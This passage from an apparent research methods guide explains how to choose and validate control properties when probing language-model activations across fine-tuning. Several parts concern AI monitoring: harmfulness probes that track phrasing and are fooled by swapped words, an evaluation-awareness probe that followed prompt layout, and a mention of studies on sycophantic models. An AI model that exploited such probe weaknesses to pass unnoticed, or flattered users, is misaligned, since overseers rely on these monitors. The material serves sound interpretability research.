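Bacon and Regier (2018), in *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, objected that such scores are weak evidence that a model has identified the main clause. In "we know who won", for example, the main verb is in the present tense but another verb is in the past. They tested summed word vectors in English, Spanish, French and Italian, and errors tended to increase with the number of verbs in a conflicting tense. This matters less for a control property than for a study of grammar, because a general gain could also make a sentence's most common tense easier for a probe to detect. But a probe trained on SentEval mostly measures that most common tense, so the property's name should reflect this.

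Bacon and Regier also offer a more accurate way to label tense. They wrote five to seven rules per language that derive the main clause's tense from Universal Dependencies annotations, and the rules were right for at least 98% of a 100-sentence sample in each language. Conneau and colleagues' automatic Tense labels were right for 85% of the 200 sentences they checked.

Current models encode tense clearly. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 1,543 sentences, each with a single unambiguous combination of tense and aspect. Some sentences came from annotated news text, and GPT-4o wrote others to fill the rarer categories. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1) were already above 0.90 at the embedding layer, before the model has processed any context.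 The best probes reached 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. For the twelve combinations of the two, they reached 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen. In Llama, the directions for tense and aspect were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.02).

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found the same across many models. They probed the activation at a word's own position for its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probe accuracy stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. Because these scores are so high, the main problem with using tense as a control is the ceiling effect.

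Researchers can make verb tense harder to probe without changing the property itself. They can read the activation at the end of a whole request, where a harmfulness probe would read it, instead of at the verb. They can also include more sentences that contain verbs in different tenses.

For languages other than English, *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in eight languages, including German and Thai. It contains about 23,000 sentences, made by extracting simple clauses and automatically putting each verb into the past, present and future, so that tense varies while the content stays the same. Some sentences are odd ("We lack sufficient information of an investigation"), but the design removes topic as a cue. The dataset has versions with and without time expressions such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow". Only the versions without them suit a control,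 because otherwise the probe can detect the time expression and ignore the verb. In English, "will" gives away the future tense in a similar way, so comparing past with present is safer.

Probes on Llama-3.1 8B could read tense from the early layers onwards, most reliably in the later ones. Tumurchuluun and colleagues also disrupted the model's input and restored its activations one layer at a time to see where this repaired its choice of tense. Restoring the attention components' output helped most around layer 16 of 32. The layers where a probe can read tense may therefore differ from those where the model relies on it most. A control property only has to be readable, so the probing result is the relevant one.

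Many chat requests are hard to label for tense because they are commands. "Write a poem about the sea" has no past or present tense, and neither SentEval's labels nor TenseLoC's cover it. Researchers can restrict all the probes, including the one for the target, to requests that have a tense, or replace tense with another grammatical property.

Tense is a bad control when the target is narrative, because stories are mostly in the past tense and instructions are not. It is also a bad control when the target is whether an event has already happened, whether a text is a report or a forecast, or how well a model reasons about time.

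### Why the three work as a set

Formality depends largely on word choice, tree depth on word arrangement, and tense on the form of particular verbs, so together they can distinguish different kinds of general gain. If fine-tuning makes a model carry more information of every kind to the last token, probe accuracy should rise for all three. If it only makes individual words easier to recognise, accuracy should rise more for formality and tense than for tree depth. A control set of tense, subject number and object number could miss this difference because all three are visible in the forms of single words.

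The properties also differ in difficulty. In the BERT results that Alajrami and Aletras quote, tense scored 90.0%, against 50% for guessing, while tree depth scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for always choosing the most common class. One is therefore likely to have room to rise even if the other does not. They are also clearest in different layers, although the evidence comes from different models. Tree depth was clearest near the bottom of Glot500-m and sentence formality in the middle and upper layers of RoBERTa-large, while tense can be read from almost every layer of current models.

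This variety partly conflicts with the need for controls that resemble the target. One compromise is to vary the kind of property but adjust each task until the base model scores similarly on all of them. Since all the probes share one layer, a control that a probe can barely read there is little use. Intermediate layers are a sensible place to start. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that, for one particular component of each layer, intermediate layers gave better probes than the final layer in all the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models it tested.

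Formality and complexity are not fully independent, because formal sentences tend to be longer and harder to read. A study that measures complexity with the Flesch-Kincaid score may in effect count one control twice. Tree depth, with sentence length held constant, overlaps less with formality.

### Rules for choosing other controls

**The control properties should be labelled on the same texts as the target property.** If each property has its own dataset, the probe may learn to recognise the dataset. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes that seemed to detect types of reasoning, using questions from three collections with different formats. Its first check was to train an identical probe to predict which collection a question came from. If that probe does equally well, the original probe's accuracy doesn't show that it detects reasoning. In the running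 example, the same 1,000 requests should therefore be labelled for harmfulness, formality, tree depth and tense.

A parser can label tree depth and tense, with a manual check of a sample. Formality is harder to label automatically. When Pavlick and Tetreault trained a formality model on one genre and tested it on another, its rank correlation with human ratings fell by 0.02 to 0.23. Rao and Tetreault applied such a model, trained on a random sample of forum sentences, to two topics from the same forum and found a correlation of only 0.38. Retraining it on 5,000 new ratings per topic raised the correlation to 0.56. It is better to have people rate the requests themselves, which is affordable for 1,000 short texts.

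**Keep label errors low.** Suppose that a share r of the test labels is wrong at random and both classes are equally common. Then

observed score = r + (1 − 2r) × true score,

which holds for both accuracy and AUROC. The constant r cancels when the base model's score is subtracted from the fine-tuned model's, so the observed gain is (1 − 2r) times the true one. With 15% of labels wrong, a true control gain of 0.06 appears as 0.042. If the target's gain is 0.08 and its labels are correct, the excess gain rises from 0.02 to 0.038, nearly double, for no reason but bad labels. Parser errors are not entirely random, and a probe can learn the regular ones, so the formula is only a guide.

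**Controls should have balanced classes and share one metric.** Even AUROC becomes noisy when one class is small. Splitting a scaled property at the median gives two equal classes. For sentence depth, this replaces SentEval's eight classes, whose accuracy can't be sensibly averaged with the AUROC of a yes-or-no property. Ideally, each control is balanced separately within the harmful and the harmless requests, which also helps keep it unrelated to the target.

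Each control property should have a base-model AUROC between roughly 0.65 and 0.85, which shows that the probe detects something and leaves room for the score to rise. Researchers can adjust the difficulty by including more or less of the middle of the formality scale, or by comparing neighbouring tree depths instead of extreme ones. They should do this on the base model before they look at the fine-tuned one.

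All the probes should train on the same number of examples, which need not be large. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) used 1,200 examples per class, about 1% of the SentEval data, because the full sets are far larger than statistical comparisons usually require. If dropping neutral requests leaves only 600 texts for formality, the other probes should also train on 600.

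Subject number (singular or plural) meets most of these conditions and is easy to label with a parser. Grammaticality offers a wider range of difficulty. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on 67 datasets. The share of datasets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13.4% in Pythia-14m to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. Researchers could choose grammatical contrasts that their base model represents only moderately well. However, those datasets consist of standalone test sentences. To use grammaticality on chat requests, researchers would have to introduce errors into copies of the requests and keep each copy in the same fold as its original.

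## Checking that a control property is unrelated to the target

Fine-tuning data can teach a model a control property along with the target, and the two can also be correlated in the texts used for probing. When most of the harmful requests in a probing dataset are informal, a formality probe can score above chance by detecting harmfulness. If fine-tuning makes harmfulness easier for a probe to detect, the formality score will rise too, and researchers will mistake part of the gain specific to harmfulness for general improvement and subtract it.

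Researchers can remove a relation between the control property and the target from the probing data by choosing different texts. The model may still have learned the relation from its fine-tuning data, so both datasets are worth checking when both are available.

### How a gain on the target leaks into a control

Take a yes-or-no target and a yes-or-no control, each with equally many "yes" and "no" labels. Let a be the share of texts on which the two labels agree. Suppose that the control probe detects nothing but the target, and that it is right about the target with probability p, whether or not the labels agree. Its answer matches the control label if it is right about the target and the labels agree, or if it is wrong and they disagree. Its accuracy on the control is therefore

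S(C) = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p.

If fine-tuning raises p by g, the control's accuracy rises by

(2a − 1)g.

With a = 0.7 and g = 15 percentage points, the control appears to gain 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, although fine-tuning did not improve it. Measured against this control alone, the excess gain is 9 points instead of 15. If two other controls show no change, the mean control gain is 2 points and the excess gain is 13. The same formula holds for AUROC, as long as the probe's score depends only on the target. In the harmfulness example, a target gain of 0.08 would make the control appear to gain 0.032.

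Only a = 0.5 prevents the leak. A share of 0.3 leaks as much as 0.7, because a probe trained on the control's labels can learn the reversed relation just as well.

A real formality probe also detects formality, which usually makes the leak smaller than the formula predicts. But some leak can remain even when formality is easy to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied linear probes that place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. They proved that, even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, such a probe will give some weight to a correlated feature if that feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary, because using it widens the gap.

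In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a model to recognise contradictions between sentences while trying to remove information about negation words, which often accompany contradictions. The accuracy of a probe for negation levelled off above 50%, at a value that depended on how often the two labels agreed. They point out that this would happen even after a perfect removal, because the features for contradiction still predict negation with accuracy a, which is also the value the formula gives for p = 1. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept of interest.

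An improvement in the control can also leak into the target's score. If fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a formality probe by 15 points and left the model's encoding of harmfulness unchanged, a harmfulness probe that relied on formality would still gain 6 points at a = 0.7.

### Balancing the labels

The first step is to cross-tabulate the labels. Here are invented counts for 1,000 requests:

| | Informal | Formal |
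|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 350 | 150 |
| Harmless | 150 | 350 |

If "harmful and informal" and "harmless and formal" count as agreement, the agreement rate is a = 0.7. If the labels were unrelated, a would fall between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of samples of this size. Even at a = 0.53, the leak would be only 6% of the target's gain, so smaller differences from 0.5 are hardly worth correcting.

The next step is to test whether the controls together predict the target. Harmful requests might be mostly formal in the past tense and mostly informal in the present tense, in which case neither property predicts harmfulness alone but the two together do. A small classifier given only the control labels and text length should have an AUROC near 0.5 for harmfulness on held-out texts. A logistic regression can detect such combinations only if its inputs include products of the labels.

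Researchers can balance the table above by keeping 150 requests from each cell, which leaves 600. They can also collect or write more requests for the two rare combinations, which takes more work but keeps the sample large. Three controls and a target make 16 combinations, and some will be almost empty. But to prevent the leak in the formula, researchers only need each control to split evenly within the harmful requests and within the harmless ones.

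A slight imbalance may matter most when the control is much easier to read than the target, as verb tense often is. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) divided their texts into the same four combinations of a target feature and a misleading one, such as length or tense. They fine-tuned several language models and varied how often the misleading feature appeared without the target. When the target was much harder to extract than the misleading feature, the models needed many more such examples to stop relying on the misleading one. The study tested whole models rather than probes, but probes also learn from whatever predicts the label.

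Some datasets make it easy to create balanced controls. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses 450 prompts in eight groups, each of which mixes safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Splitting the eight groups into two sets of four, in all 35 possible ways, gives 35 labels that are almost unrelated to safety. The study added three more labels based on wording and length, then compared four base models with versions fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 30° to 35°, and the directions for the 38 unrelated labels had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. The group-based labels are easy to add as extra controls, but each represents an arbitrary mix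 of topics rather than a linguistic property.

Length needs its own check because it is related to formality, complexity and many possible targets. In Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness, the median benchmark question was 248 characters long, compared with 113 for ordinary user prompts. She sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of user prompts for each bin, which left 1,076 texts per class. A classifier that receives only the length can test whether such matching worked. On the prompts with shared alarming words, its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance.

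Finally, researchers can test the probe across combinations. If they train a formality probe on harmless requests alone, harmfulness never varies during training and the probe cannot learn to use it as a cue. Kumar and colleagues use such a "clean" probe as a reference for the ordinary one and compare the two on the rare combinations, here formal harmful requests and informal harmless ones. A formality probe that detects only harmfulness, with 80% accuracy, will score 80% on the common combinations and 20% on the rare ones. Its overall accuracy of 62% would hide this. Their spuriousness score is

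|1 − (accuracy of the ordinary probe) / (accuracy of the clean probe)|,

with both accuracies measured on the rare combinations. If the ordinary probe reaches 60% there and the clean one 75%, the score is 0.2.

Sometimes balancing is impossible. Many words, for example, almost always belong to the same grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may mostly detect word identity. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) propose reversing the prediction. They use a regression to predict the activations from all the labelled features together, then remove one set of features and measure how much less variance the regression explains. In their experiments, syntactic and lexical features each explained some variance that the other did not. The method measures how much a property shapes the activations, which is slightly different from how easily a probe can read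 it.

### Two probes that detected form

Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, studied how speakers use sentence form to convey a difference in meaning. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something less usual, such as jumping in front of it. The language model DeBERTa showed no sign of drawing this inference. On all 188 test items, it classified the sentence as neither supporting nor contradicting a statement about how the event happened.

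Linear probes at first seemed to show that the model represented the distinction without using it. Butnaru and colleagues trained one probe at each of the model's 24 layers to separate sentences like "The chef melted the butter" from sentences like "The chef caused the butter to melt". Accuracy was 100% from layer 4 to layer 11. They then replaced "caused" with "wanted", "watched", "allowed" or "expected", which keeps a similar structure but does not suggest an unusual way of melting butter. A probe specific to causation should have performed at chance on these sentences, but accuracy was between 87.5% and 97.5% at the five layers they report. They concluded that the original probe had largely tracked sentence complexity, meaning whether a clause had another clause inside it.

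In the original probing data, causative form and complexity agreed on every sentence, so a was 1. The formula gives a leak equal to the whole gain, and no subtraction could separate the two properties. Comparing "caused" with "wanted" would hold the structure constant, but a probe could tell them apart by recognising the verb. The controls also do not rule out a weak causative signal. At layer 4, the original probe reached 100% and the control probe reached 87.5%, while accuracy on the individual types of control sentence was near chance (55.6%). Butnaru and colleagues accept that early layers may carry some information specific to causation.

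Devbunova found that a probe for evaluation awareness had followed layout, using a two-by-two design that varied context (evaluation or ordinary use) and format (benchmark layout or free text). For the evaluation context, she used questions from three well-known benchmarks as the prompts in benchmark layout and the first lines of dialogues from a reasoning test as the prompts in free text. For ordinary use, she took opening messages from real chatbot conversations as the free-text prompts and had a language model rewrite them in a benchmark layout.

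The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluations at layer 24.

| Training data | Evaluation, benchmark layout | Evaluation, free text | Ordinary use, free text | Ordinary use, benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real messages only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe flagged the rewritten messages and missed the evaluation prompts in free text. Checking the rewritten prompts mattered because unchecked rewrites would have made the probe's dependence on layout look much weaker. Some contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in, and before Devbunova removed these, the first probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations.

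*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says the second probe recovered a genuine signal of context, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the first probe. Devbunova tested the second probe on a random fifth of the same data, in which all the free-text evaluation prompts came from one dialogue collection and all the ordinary prompts from another, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections. She also says the dialogue openings only approximate an evaluation, since an isolated first line may not indicate a test. Testing the probe on prompts from new sources for each of the four combinations would give stronger evidence.

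### Text-only baselines

Balancing works only for cues that researchers have thought of and labelled. A text-only baseline can reveal other cues, because it learns from any words that predict the label.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten emotions, using 400 short descriptions of situations for each. Chance accuracy was 10%. A classifier based on weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and the best probe, at layer 11, reached 63.6%. A probe on the model's initial token embeddings, which contain no context, reached 54.5%. About five sixths of the best probe's advantage over chance was therefore available from the words alone, and the model's layers added about nine percentage points. The gain varied between emotions. For "devastated" against "sad", the activations gave 75.5% and the words 66.7%, but for "afraid" against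 "terrified", the words did slightly better, with 61.4% against 60.3%.

Words also predicted the label in a study of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational questions into six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, used 1,128 questions and four models. Word counts alone gave 73% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for chance and about 90% for the probes. Verbs help predict the level because "define" and "list" suggest remembering, "justify" suggests evaluating and "design" suggests creating.

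Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that the probes detect more than wording, because of the remaining gap and because the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels. That is plausible, but word counts ignore word order, and a better text classifier might close part of the gap. Their check on length is not very reassuring either, because the difference in length between levels only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053, against the usual threshold of 0.05). A significance test also does not show how well length predicts the level, which a length-only classifier would.

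Some properties are much easier to predict from the words alone than others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports text-only AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but for sentiment the text-only score was 13 points lower than a probe's. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies models that tell users what they want to hear, the text-only and probe AUROCs differed by 0.01 to 0.03 for one model and by 0.03 to 0.08 for another.

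The choice of baseline also matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe's score as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest of several baselines. On the prompts with shared alarming words, a classifier that used sequences of three to five characters reached an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words. The four base-model probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, a lead of 0.15 to 0.20 over the stronger baseline. When the same classifiers judged 2,474 prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Scores should also be compared at the same amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-based score for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.836 with 500.

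Subtracting the text-only score from the probe's score can mislead. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examined this difference as a way to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. In simulations where the model had not seen them, the method raised a false alarm in 3% of cases when the text-only baseline used 96 features and in 99% when it used 1,200. A classifier with more features is harder to fit on limited data, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% and the probe looked better by comparison.

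A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem, because the text-only score is the same for both models and cancels out of the gain. In Braun's results on real models, the method corrected for surface differences by subtracting a noisy estimate. Including that estimate's uncertainty raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The excess gain E also subtracts an estimate, the mean control gain, so the confidence interval for E should include that estimate's uncertainty.

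Text-only scores are still useful for comparing gains between properties. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) places each probe score between a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs such as the words, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom. Suppose harmfulness has a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.90, while tree depth has a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.85. A gain of 0.05 then covers half of the headroom for harmfulness but only a sixth for tree depth. For real language models the ceiling has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too low exaggerates the share of the headroom that a gain covers. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including geography and truth. Some held up against a text-only floor, but the text largely explained others.

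Two feature sets can also give equal scores while containing different information. Words and activations might each give 75% accuracy, while a classifier that receives both reaches 85%. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore compares a probe that receives the baseline features and the activations together with one that receives only the baseline features. Researchers could apply this to fine-tuning by adding the same word counts to the base and the fine-tuned activations. If the fine-tuned activations still give higher accuracy, the gain is unlikely to come only from encoding individual words more clearly.

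### Why a high text-only score does not settle the matter

A high text-only score shows that a probe could succeed by using the wording, but the probe may have used something else that also predicts the label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) demonstrated this difference between the cues a model could use and those it does use in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only one of the two sentences was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw both, so single sentences in the dataset clearly contained cues to the label.

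To test whether the full model relied on cues in part of the input, Srikanth and Rudinger took 600 examples that a partial-input or word-based model had answered correctly. They kept the sentence containing the cue and edited the rest of the input so that the right answer changed. The full model was right on at least 75% of the edited examples for seven of the eight kinds of change, and on 42% for the other. A word-based model was right on only 16% of one half of the set and 24% of the other. The full model had therefore mostly used the context. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and found that reliance on such cues depends on the task and the data.

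For probes that detect harmful requests, a similar test gave the opposite result. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that word-based classifiers mostly exceeded 95% accuracy, close to the probes' 98% or more. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content but keep the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests, so they recognised only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. After a paraphrase that changed the phrasing but kept the harmless content, they recognised 83% to 100%.

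This result is about what the probes learned, and the activations may still contain a better signal. Wang and colleagues used general instructions from other datasets as harmless training examples, so phrasing and harmfulness were closely related, as layout and context were for Devbunova's first probe. Training on balanced combinations of phrasing and harmfulness might have produced a different probe.

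Researchers can use the same kind of edit to check a control. If they turn a harmless request into a harmful one but keep its tone and grammar, a formality probe should give both versions nearly the same score. If the score changes consistently, the probe is partly detecting harmfulness, and some of the target's gain will also show up in the control.

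## Knowing what fine-tuning does to properties it was not aimed at

Even well-chosen controls are hard to interpret without some idea of how their scores usually change after fine-tuning. The excess gain accounts for fine-tuning that makes every property easier to read, but in published before-and-after comparisons, properties unrelated to the fine-tuning task mostly stay about as easy to read or become slightly harder.

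### Early results from BERT and its relatives

The most detailed comparisons, from 2020 and 2021, use BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Each text given to these models starts with a special token, usually called CLS. To fine-tune the models for sentence classification, researchers put a small classifier on top of this token's representation and trained the whole network on one labelled task.

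*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* fine-tuned all three models on four tasks: judging grammaticality, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. It then used linear probes to test every layer for three SentEval properties: whether a sentence contains two swapped neighbouring words, a noun or verb that does not fit, or two clauses in reversed order.

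Most of the changes were in the upper half of each model. Training on grammaticality raised the accuracy of CLS-token probes on swapped words by 4.7 percentage points in BERT, 5.4 in RoBERTa and 3.4 in ALBERT, averaged over layers 7 to 12. With mean pooling, the gains shrank to 1.5, 1.7 and 0.7 points. Very few CLS-token probes on fine-tuned models beat a mean-pooled probe on the corresponding base model. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from information that the base model already held at other tokens.

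The losses depended less on pooling. Training on sentiment lowered accuracy on swapped words by 4.6 to 7.2 points at the CLS token and by 2.7 to 4.9 points with mean pooling.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) probed BERT for eight properties before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. To judge the size of the changes, they also probed BERT's embedding layer, which doesn't use context, and a copy of BERT with random weights. The table shows the base model's F1 scores for four of the properties and how much the other scores differ from them.

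| Property | Base model | Embedding layer only | Random weights | After entailment | After question answering | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −8.99 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase types | 84.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −13.57 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −20.68 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

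Fine-tuning lowered scores in 21 of the 24 combinations of eight properties and three tasks, and two thirds of those losses were smaller than one point. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint moved scores by about 0.7 points, so many of the individual losses could be chance, although nearly all the changes were in the same direction. The losses were also much smaller than those from removing context or using random weights. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget linguistic structure.

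The only large gain was in the probe for phrase types, after fine-tuning on dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe for those links gained only 0.18 points, probably because the base model already scored 95.45. A study that used only the probe for links would have missed the gain in phrase types.

In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) probed BERT for 68 linguistic features, including measures of complexity and verb tense. They fine-tuned ten copies of the model, each to distinguish English sentences by Italian speakers from those by speakers of one other language. They then used regression probes at the CLS token to predict each feature in about 24,000 annotated sentences, and scored the probes by the rank correlation between predicted and true values.

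Almost every feature became harder to read from the final layer. In the copy trained on Spanish and Italian writers, the correlation fell by 0.06 for tree depth, 0.12 for lexical density, 0.09 for the share of past-tense verbs and 0.17 for the share of third-person present verbs. In the copy trained on Turkish and Italian writers, the drops for the same features were 0.01, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06. Miaschi and colleagues report that tense was the class of features whose correlations fell significantly in all ten copies. They suggest that, because all the writers answered the same essay questions, their verb forms were too similar to help identify their native language.

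These losses are probably larger than a typical probing study would find. The final layer at the CLS token feeds directly into the new classifier, so fine-tuning is most likely to displace other information there. Still, probing performance on tense and complexity can clearly fall after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

*On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) tracks how grammatical information changes during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on six tasks with five random seeds each, saved 30 checkpoints per run, and tested how well a probe at layer 7 could reconstruct each sentence's grammatical tree. Training on parsing improved the reconstructed trees early on. Training on semantic roles (who did what to whom) lowered the probe's score by about 12 points near the start. Part-of-speech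 tagging also made the trees worse, although the researchers had expected it to reinforce grammatical information. The names of a fine-tuning task and a control property are evidently a poor guide to whether the task will improve the property, harm it or leave it unchanged.

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues present their results as contradicting those of Merchant and colleagues, but the disagreement is partly about metrics. The 12-point loss is in the share of links between words that the probe recovered correctly, while the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in the syntax tree stayed stable for the same task. Merchant and colleagues also saw larger drops in the recovery of exact trees than in rank correlations. A control for sentence structure could therefore look damaged or intact depending on the metric, which is a good reason to choose the metric in advance.

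### Evidence from newer models

Chat models learn from varied conversations, so one might expect their fine-tuning to disturb unrelated properties less than training on a single labelled task. The evidence on grammatical form mostly supports this. Li and Subramani's study included six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. At the five depths they report for English, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in four of the pairs: Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell at every depth, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Gemma 2 2B lost 1.9 points at the embedding layer and gained 1.2 at the last layer.

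This stability is weaker evidence against a general gain than it seems, because most base scores were already near the maximum and the probes read each word at its own position rather than at the end of the text.

The same study also probed for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and the results hint that some fine-tuning makes individual words easier to recognise. At the last layer, accuracy rose in four of the six pairs, by 1.7 points in Pythia, 2.4 in Gemma, 3.4 in Llama and 5.5 in the smaller Qwen model. At middle depth, it rose in three pairs and fell in three. If fine-tuning does have this effect, probing accuracy could rise for a text property that depends on particular words, without any improvement specific to that property.

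Another way to measure how much fine-tuning has changed is to apply the base model's probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* did this with probes for unsafe prompts in four model families, testing both chat versions and versions trained on another model's reasoning. On the prompts that share alarming words, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

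The effect also depends on the type of training. In the same study, the cosine similarity between a model's activations and those of its base model was 0.79 to 0.96 for versions trained on another model's reasoning, and at least 0.9998 for checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning alone. Control properties can hardly change when the activations are nearly identical, so stable controls after such training are weak evidence that a gain is specific.

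Training time matters as well, because representations can keep changing long after a model's behaviour has settled. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules (half, in the main experiment). The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but it took orders of magnitude more training before they stopped representing an omitted rule and its permitted equivalents as the same.

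Luo and colleagues traced the slow change to random variation between training batches. With the optimiser they used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. After t steps, the distance moved grows as ηt if the steps keep pointing the same way, but only as η√t if their directions are random. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a consistent change and to 1/η² for random drift. In their measurements, behaviour changed on the first timescale and representations on the second, as predicted. Tripling the learning rate would make the same amount of drift happen in a ninth as many steps.

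They saw a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. Tense and sentence structure remain useful for predicting almost any text, so their representations may drift less than those of a language dropped from training, but control scores that are flat after a short run could still fall in a longer one.

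### Why a retrained probe absorbs a constant shift

Some fine-tuning changes a model's activations on every text, even those unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and the version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

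When the researchers added a scaled copy of the average difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that could see such results identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only send prompts to the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

A shift like this need not affect probe scores. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, so that h′ = h + δ. A base-model probe with weights w and constant b computes w · h + b. On the shifted activations, a probe can keep the same weights and change only its constant, the intercept, to b′ = b − w · δ. It then computes

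w · h′ + b′ = w · h + w · δ + b − w · δ = w · h + b.

Every prediction is the same as before, and so is the penalty on large weights, which depends on w and not on b. Retraining the probe after a constant shift therefore gives the same weights and the same held-out score for every property.

A probe without an intercept lacks this protection. The formula for the linear probe in Li and Subramani, for example, has no constant term. The shift could even help such a probe, because w · δ can act as the missing intercept, and many properties might then seem to improve at once. Subtracting each model's mean activation from its own activations removes the problem.

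The shift can also affect a base-model probe applied without retraining, but only on some metrics. It adds w · δ to every text's score, so the order of the texts and the AUROC stay the same. Accuracy can still fall sharply because the old cut-off is wrong for the shifted scores. The stable AUROCs of the transferred safety probes therefore do not show that their cut-offs would still work.

Minder and colleagues found that real shifts varied with a token's position and generally carried less information at later positions. Suppose that only the first five tokens of a text shift, each by δ. Mean pooling over n tokens then moves the activation by 5δ/n, which is δ/2 for a text of ten tokens and δ/10 for a text of 50. The size of the shift now depends on the length of the text, so any property correlated with length may become easier to read from the activation. Balancing length within each class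 prevents this.

Such shifts are mainly a concern with narrow training data. Minder and colleagues detected little or no trace after ordinary chat training, and adding just one unrelated text for every ten narrow fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably.

### When the controls fall

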